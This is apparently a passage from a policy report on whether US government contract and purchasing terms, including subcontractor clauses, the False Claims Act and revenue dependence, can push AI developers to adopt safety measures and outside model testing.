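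Contract terms can also reach a contractor's suppliers. The Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI" binds subcontractors at every level. A June presidential memorandum directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's AI policies, even if they are only subcontractors. Where no such rule exists, a contractor that certifies its compliance still has a reason to demand audits and incident reports from the company whose model it uses, because a supplier's failure to comply could expose the contractor to a False Claims Act case. The supplier may accept these demands to keep the customer.

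Purchase terms should work well for features that come with the product. If agencies insisted on a filter against requests for help with biological weapons, a developer might well install it for everyone. The terms would work less well for testing and internal use. OpenAI ran the Medicare agent without the usual safeguards, and no customer was going to use that version, so there was no product for the government's terms to apply to.

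The most widely adopted contract terms so far also have little to do with severe harm. The Energy Department's clause is about neutrality, and GSA's is mainly about government data.

### How much developers depend on government money

Purchasing terms influence only developers that want the business. Reliable figures on how much of developers' revenue comes from governments are scarce, but the known contracts give a rough upper limit. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $100 million a year, which would be 1% of the revenue of a company that makes $10 billion a year.

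Civilian agencies would pay $700 million a year if GSA's deals cost roughly $200 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees they cover. Even if a single developer won all of it, that would be only 7% of its $10 billion in revenue. The real share is probably much smaller, because several developers divide the work and the estimate may be too high. A developer that found a safety condition expensive could afford to give up that revenue.

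The indirect business may be worth more, since Anthropic feared that its exclusion would cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The threat of losing that much could push a developer to accept outside testing of models it had not yet sold, provided the government asked for the tests and had people who could judge the results.
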